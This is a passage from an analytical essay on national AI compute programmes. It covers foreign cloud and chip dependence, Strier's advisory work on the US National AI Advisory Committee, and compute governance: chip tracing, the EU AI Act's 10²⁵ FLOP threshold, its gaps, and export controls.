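European companies ran at most six of the 84 such regions outside the United States and China, so American or Chinese companies ran at least 78, or 93 percent. American law can compel an American cloud company to hand over data it stores abroad, so a data centre that such a company runs in Frankfurt may be subject to American as well as German law.

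But the 93 percent figure counts only partly against Strier, because the study left out smaller local providers, the companies he wanted governments to work with. If Orange runs a data centre in France, the machines are in France and under a French company. His telecoms proposal therefore addresses both location and ownership, whereas attracting an American cloud company would address only location.

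It does not reduce dependence on foreign chips. Most of the accelerators in the study were NVIDIA's, and factories in Taiwan made the vast majority. *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a Voronoi chart based on the Oxford data, shows only the United States and China getting accelerators from domestic suppliers. By that standard, France and Japan also depend on foreign suppliers.

Silicon diversity removes only some of this dependence. A government that can buy from both AMD and NVIDIA can bargain over price, and it has an alternative if one of them runs short or drops a product. But both companies are American and subject to the same export rules, and both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their leading chips. A decision in Washington or a blockade of Taiwan would affect both. A Chinese supplier would reduce the dependence on Washington but create a new one on Beijing. A small country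 that can afford only one cluster will probably fill it with one company's chips. The most it can do is insist on software that runs on either company's chips, so that the next purchase is open to competition.

Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a review of products from NVIDIA, Microsoft and others, similarly concludes that the industry's products increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies.

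Strier's best reply is that partial control is still useful. Customers lose a cloud service as soon as a foreign company shuts it off, but a chip already in a national data centre keeps working for years after the supplier stops delivering, which gives a government time to find another source. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" in place of full sovereignty. Under this approach, a government would map what it depends on at each layer, from minerals to finished models, then diversify its suppliers and require portable software. Strier's advice on suppliers fits this plan well, but his call to build supercomputers fits only if the government finds that a lack of domestic machines is the dependence most worth reducing.

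### Machines without a purpose

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes the strongest case that many countries are building the wrong things. His 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions* describes four goals that could justify a national programme. A country might want enough compute to run its most sensitive AI systems at home, such as those that manage a power grid. It might also want to run all the AI its economy uses, to train specialised models for purposes such as defence, or to train models that compete with the world's best. Each goal needs different facilities or chips. Sensitive systems need very secure buildings. Training a specialised model may take a small number of the newest chips, while everyday inference can run on older ones.

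For this reason Leicht rejects the idea that a government can buy chips now and decide later how to use them. Most of the projects he looked at aimed for the equivalent of 100,000 to 500,000 H100s within two years and had done little analysis of demand. He expected the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's projects together to reach perhaps 2 percent of the world's compute in early 2027, too little to influence the market.

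Leicht doesn't mention Strier, and the two agree more than that line suggests. Strier's 2021 question, whether a country has enough compute for its ambitions, can't be answered until the government decides what those ambitions are, which is what Leicht is asking governments to do. Leicht's position does conflict with Strier's 2026 advice to build and to act quickly. Leicht's list also omits teaching, which was the purpose of the Indonesian cluster and is a good reason to buy a small one.

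CSET argues that adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the technological frontier. A health ministry with a fixed budget might help more patients by buying a foreign service this year than by waiting for a national data centre, even if the data centre would be in constant use.

Evidence on how countries use their machines is thin, and much of it comes from the companies that supplied them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by July 2025 more than two dozen software companies and start-ups in Indonesia were using the AI infrastructure of the telecoms company Indosat, an NVIDIA partner. The machines were therefore in use, but the number of customers doesn't show how much of their capacity was used. NVIDIA reports that AI agents at France's economy and finance ministry cut document searches from two days to two minutes and saved €2 million for 10,000 employees.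 That is €200 per employee, and NVIDIA doesn't mention what the system cost. The ministry might have saved the same time with machines rented in another country, so the savings are stronger evidence for using AI than for owning the computers.

Strier could answer that compute is scarce and that a country can rent out its spare capacity. NVIDIA's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on 1 December 2026 that demand for its infrastructure still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). But demand for new chips doesn't guarantee customers for a small national data centre with expensive electricity. Leicht points out that such a centre has to compete on price with American cloud companies and the Gulf states, and that the most profitable contracts go to providers with large, dependable capacity. Governments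 could settle much of this argument by publishing how many hours their accelerators are busy, who uses them and how the hourly cost compares with renting.

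## Strier's US advisory role and what national compute means for AI safety

Strier asks whether countries have enough compute. People who worry about dangerous AI also want to know who has enough compute to build it and whether a government would notice. For about three years, Strier sat on a US government committee that had to advise on both competitiveness and safety.

### His place on the National AI Advisory Committee

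Congress created the committee (NAIAC) through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to advise the president and the White House's AI office. The law gives it thirteen subjects, including American competitiveness, international cooperation, whether the government deals adequately with safety and security, and "progress toward artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match or outperform people at a very wide range of tasks.

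According to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023), the commerce secretary received 487 nominations and appointed 27 members to unpaid three-year terms. One of them, Zoë Baird, resigned in October 2022 to join the Commerce Department, leaving 26 members when the report came out in May 2023. They included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, academics, a trade union official and Jack Clark, Strier's co-chair at the OECD.

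Baird had also chaired the working group on international cooperation, and Strier had succeeded him by the time of the report. AMD calls Strier the group's "first-year chair", which is true but omits Baird. Strier also belonged to the group on US leadership and competitiveness. The committee presented its report as a consensus and warned that it did not necessarily reflect each member's complete opinion, so its proposals are weak evidence of Strier's own views.

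Members had to recuse themselves from discussions and votes on matters in which they or their employers had a financial interest, unless an exception or waiver applied. The report's summary of these rules does not name anyone who did. Whether anyone recused themselves matters for at least one of the international proposals, a coalition to speed up the use of AI for climate work. This work would include "Earth-scale Digital Twins", detailed simulations of the planet that need enormous computing power. NVIDIA had announced its own such project, Earth-2, in 2021. The idea also had support from people with no commercial interest in it, and it is unclear who suggested it to the committee.

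### What the committee proposed on compute

The international chapter contains little about compute. Its most expensive new proposal was a Multilateral AI Research Institute, with a physical centre in the United States and at least $60 million from Congress over five years. Allied countries would pool resources there for research and training. The committee also wanted more money for technology diplomacy, as well as translations and workshops to spread the American framework for managing AI risks. It mentioned that the United Kingdom had just finished a study of its domestic compute. But none of the report's 24 recommended actions called for a similar US study, although Strier had spent two years urging governments to conduct them.

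The committee's main proposal on compute, in the chapter on research, was for the White House and Congress to build the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and tools for students, universities, small companies and others who could not afford their own. This addresses the compute divide within a country, regardless of how the country compares with others. The committee cautioned against "further centralization of power within industry" and wanted several suppliers. Clark belonged to the working group on research, but Strier did not. President Biden ordered a pilot of the resource in October 2023.

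According to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), the committee separately recommended in August 2023 that the government make sure global AI summits include representatives of emerging economies, or else approach these countries directly. The report's summary of the recommendation does not mention compute. Strier's work in Thailand and Indonesia would have given him relevant experience, but the summary doesn't name the members who drafted the recommendation.

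### Existential risk and AI safety

NAIAC's two-sentence *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) addresses the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The committee held that arguments about this danger "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits.

The statement is about priorities and doesn't deny the risk. Five months earlier, the committee had asked for research into new kinds of harm, "including existential risks", and the international chapter of its first report had suggested that agreements between countries could help reduce such risks. In the same month as the statement, NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) called the dangers of unchecked development "vast". Still, in its only formal statement on existential risk, the committee told people not to let the subject distract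 them. *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), which the advocacy group Center for AI Policy sent on 18 October, pointed out that the committee's legal duties included following progress toward artificial general intelligence.

The practical recommendations are more useful, partly because many would help with both present and future risks. In October 2023 the committee proposed a rapid response team, backed by several agencies, to monitor risks. In November it proposed a trial system for reporting harm that AI causes after its release. In December it recommended that the government set up an AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), although NIST had launched one the month before.

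NAIAC's *AI Safety* (May 2024) advised the new institute to cover everything from biased decisions by simple systems to the possible use of advanced models in chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. The committee called the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative" and asked for more government money for research. That judgement is more than two years old, and models have become far more capable since. The committee also noted that 86 percent of evaluations of generative AI covered only what a system could do, not how people used it or how it affected society. Strier was on the committee at the time but isn't among the six members named as contributors.

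None of these safety recommendations uses compute to find or restrict dangerous projects. That fits the committee's view that safety depends heavily on where and how people use a model, since a rule based on training compute applies before anyone has used the model.

Strier's term was due to end in April 2025, according to NAIAC's archived web page *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025). By about January 2025 he was an ordinary member of the international group, which two other people chaired. The Department of Commerce can give members a second term, but there is no clear evidence that he received one, so he most likely left in April 2025, though he may have left slightly earlier or later. In his last months there, the committee was preparing advice for the new Trump administration. It approved a draft with ten priority areas on 28 January, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft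 Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025).

Strier's views on catastrophic risk, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and export controls are unclear. His best-known arguments are about growth, access and supply. Export controls reduced sales at both NVIDIA and AMD, but it would be unfair to infer his opinion from that.

### Why chips are easier to govern than software

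Compute governance means using control over AI compute, or knowledge of it, to oversee who develops powerful AI and how. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account, comparing compute with the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it almost for free, and governments can't easily get the copies back. A chip is a physical object, so a government can stop a company from exporting it. Chips are also easy to count, and their speeds are known. A training run on thousands of them needs a big building with a lot of electricity and cooling, which is hard to hide.

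The supply chain also helps, because it runs mostly through NVIDIA, TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips' circuits. A government that can influence these three companies can influence most of the market.

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways to use compute to govern AI. Governments can monitor AI development, for example by making cloud companies report very large training runs. They can change who gets compute, for example by subsidising universities. And they can enforce rules by denying chips to violators. Public compute programmes like the ones Strier promotes change who gets compute, so his agenda overlaps with compute governance.

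Tracing chips after their sale is harder. One proposal is for each chip to answer an encrypted message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China. Without checks like this, governments have to guess how many chips are smuggled. Tracking is so poor that CNAS's 2025 estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

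### How big a machine has to be

Suppose a developer has 10,000 accelerators, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the speed of an H100 in the number format commonly used for training. The developer trains a model for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40 percent of the top speed. The training run uses 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a hundred times the compute used for GPT-3.

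It is also about three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold.

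The same calculation shows which national machines could matter for this rule. The table assumes that each machine works on a single model without interruption, at 40 percent of its top speed.

| Machine | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Indonesia's planned cluster (25 petaFLOPS) | 32 years |
| Scaleway's cluster in France (1,016 H100s) | 9 months |
| 10,000 accelerators, as in the example | 29 days |
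| 100,000 accelerators | 3 days |

The Indonesian cluster is too small to matter for the threshold, and the French one could reach it only if it were used for almost nothing else for most of a year. But most of the national projects that Leicht examined aimed for the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s, enough to pass the threshold more than a hundred times a year.

### What counting compute can't catch

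The size of a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was one of the strongest freely available models of its time. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it has to identify the model by some means other than training compute.

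Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so any fixed threshold misses more of the capable models over time. A specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can run or modify it with far less compute than it took to train.

Inference is a growing problem for the approach. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a 2025 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that developers can make a model perform better by letting it do more computation on each question. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in ability, depending on how much their users spend on inference. Counting chips would still help, because running such a model at scale takes many of them, but a threshold for training compute would not.

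### Planning for enough compute and watching for danger

Clark and Heim, who both worked on the OECD blueprint, have also contributed to compute governance. Heim was a lead author of the 2024 paper. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper that Clark wrote with many others, recommended that AI laboratories measure a project's compute precisely and that governments fund more academic compute so that outsiders could check companies' claims. Both agendas depend on governments knowing which machines exist, where they are and who runs them.

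They need different details, though. The blueprint's planning questions are about sufficiency, access and resilience, and officials could answer all of them without noticing a dangerous training run. If one company uses all 10,000 accelerators from the earlier example for 90 days, it can train a model with three times the compute of the EU threshold. If 1,000 research groups share them equally over the same period, each group gets about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of what GPT-3 needed. The country's capacity and utilisation are the same in both cases. A planner would probably care about the difference because it affects access, but a safety regulator would need to know the size of the largest job and which customer was behind it.

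Governments could collect that information fairly easily for machines they pay for, by requiring operators to report any job above a certain size as a condition of funding. Collecting it for private clouds would be harder, since even the OECD has no chip counts for them.

### Whether national compute makes AI safer

National compute could help with AI safety by giving academics the accelerators they need to study how models fail, since few universities can afford many. Government testers need accelerators too, and the United Kingdom gave its AI Security Institute priority access to the country's public AI computers. But testing usually takes much less compute than training, and testing a company's private model also requires the company's cooperation. A national supercomputer is therefore most useful for studying models that anyone can download.

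A government also has jurisdiction over data centres on its own territory, so it can send inspectors, demand records and order the operator to stop a training run. It has much less power over a data centre abroad, even if its own citizens are the customers. This is a better safety argument for domestic compute than Strier's comparisons with roads and water grids, but it applies whoever owns the data centres. Public ownership might even weaken oversight, because a ministry that has spent billions on a national AI project has a reason to regulate it leniently.

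The main danger is that more countries and companies will be able to build very powerful models. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Most of that growth would happen even without national programmes, as chips improve and companies spend more. But every new state-backed developer is another organisation for regulators to monitor, possibly in a country without the staff to do it. Governments that see AI as a race may also be less willing to delay a release for safety testing. This worry applies mainly to the largest projects, and if Leicht's forecast is right, even the EU's gigafactories will be too small to lead AI development.

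So the effect on safety depends a lot on size. A few hundred accelerators shared among universities would provide much of the research benefit and add almost no developers who can train the most powerful models. A cluster of 100,000 built for a national champion would add such a developer but provide little of the research benefit, unless the government reserved part of it for public research and testing. Strier's question of whether a country has "enough" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

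Export controls create a more direct conflict. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced limits on how much compute most other countries could import, but the Trump administration dropped the plan in May. Under it, many governments could have followed Strier's advice only up to a limit set by the United States. Without it, more chips go to more countries, and officials have more places to check for resale or for Chinese companies renting the machines remotely. A large, publicly owned data centre is at least easier to inspect than a chain of small trading companies, and the United States can make inspections a condition of the sale.

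Compute governance works best when a few companies control the chip supply, but Strier calls for silicon diversity so that buyers have more choice. Little changes if a country buys from AMD as well as NVIDIA, because Washington can restrict both, but if it turns to Chinese chips, the United States and its allies lose much of their ability to withhold or trace the hardware.
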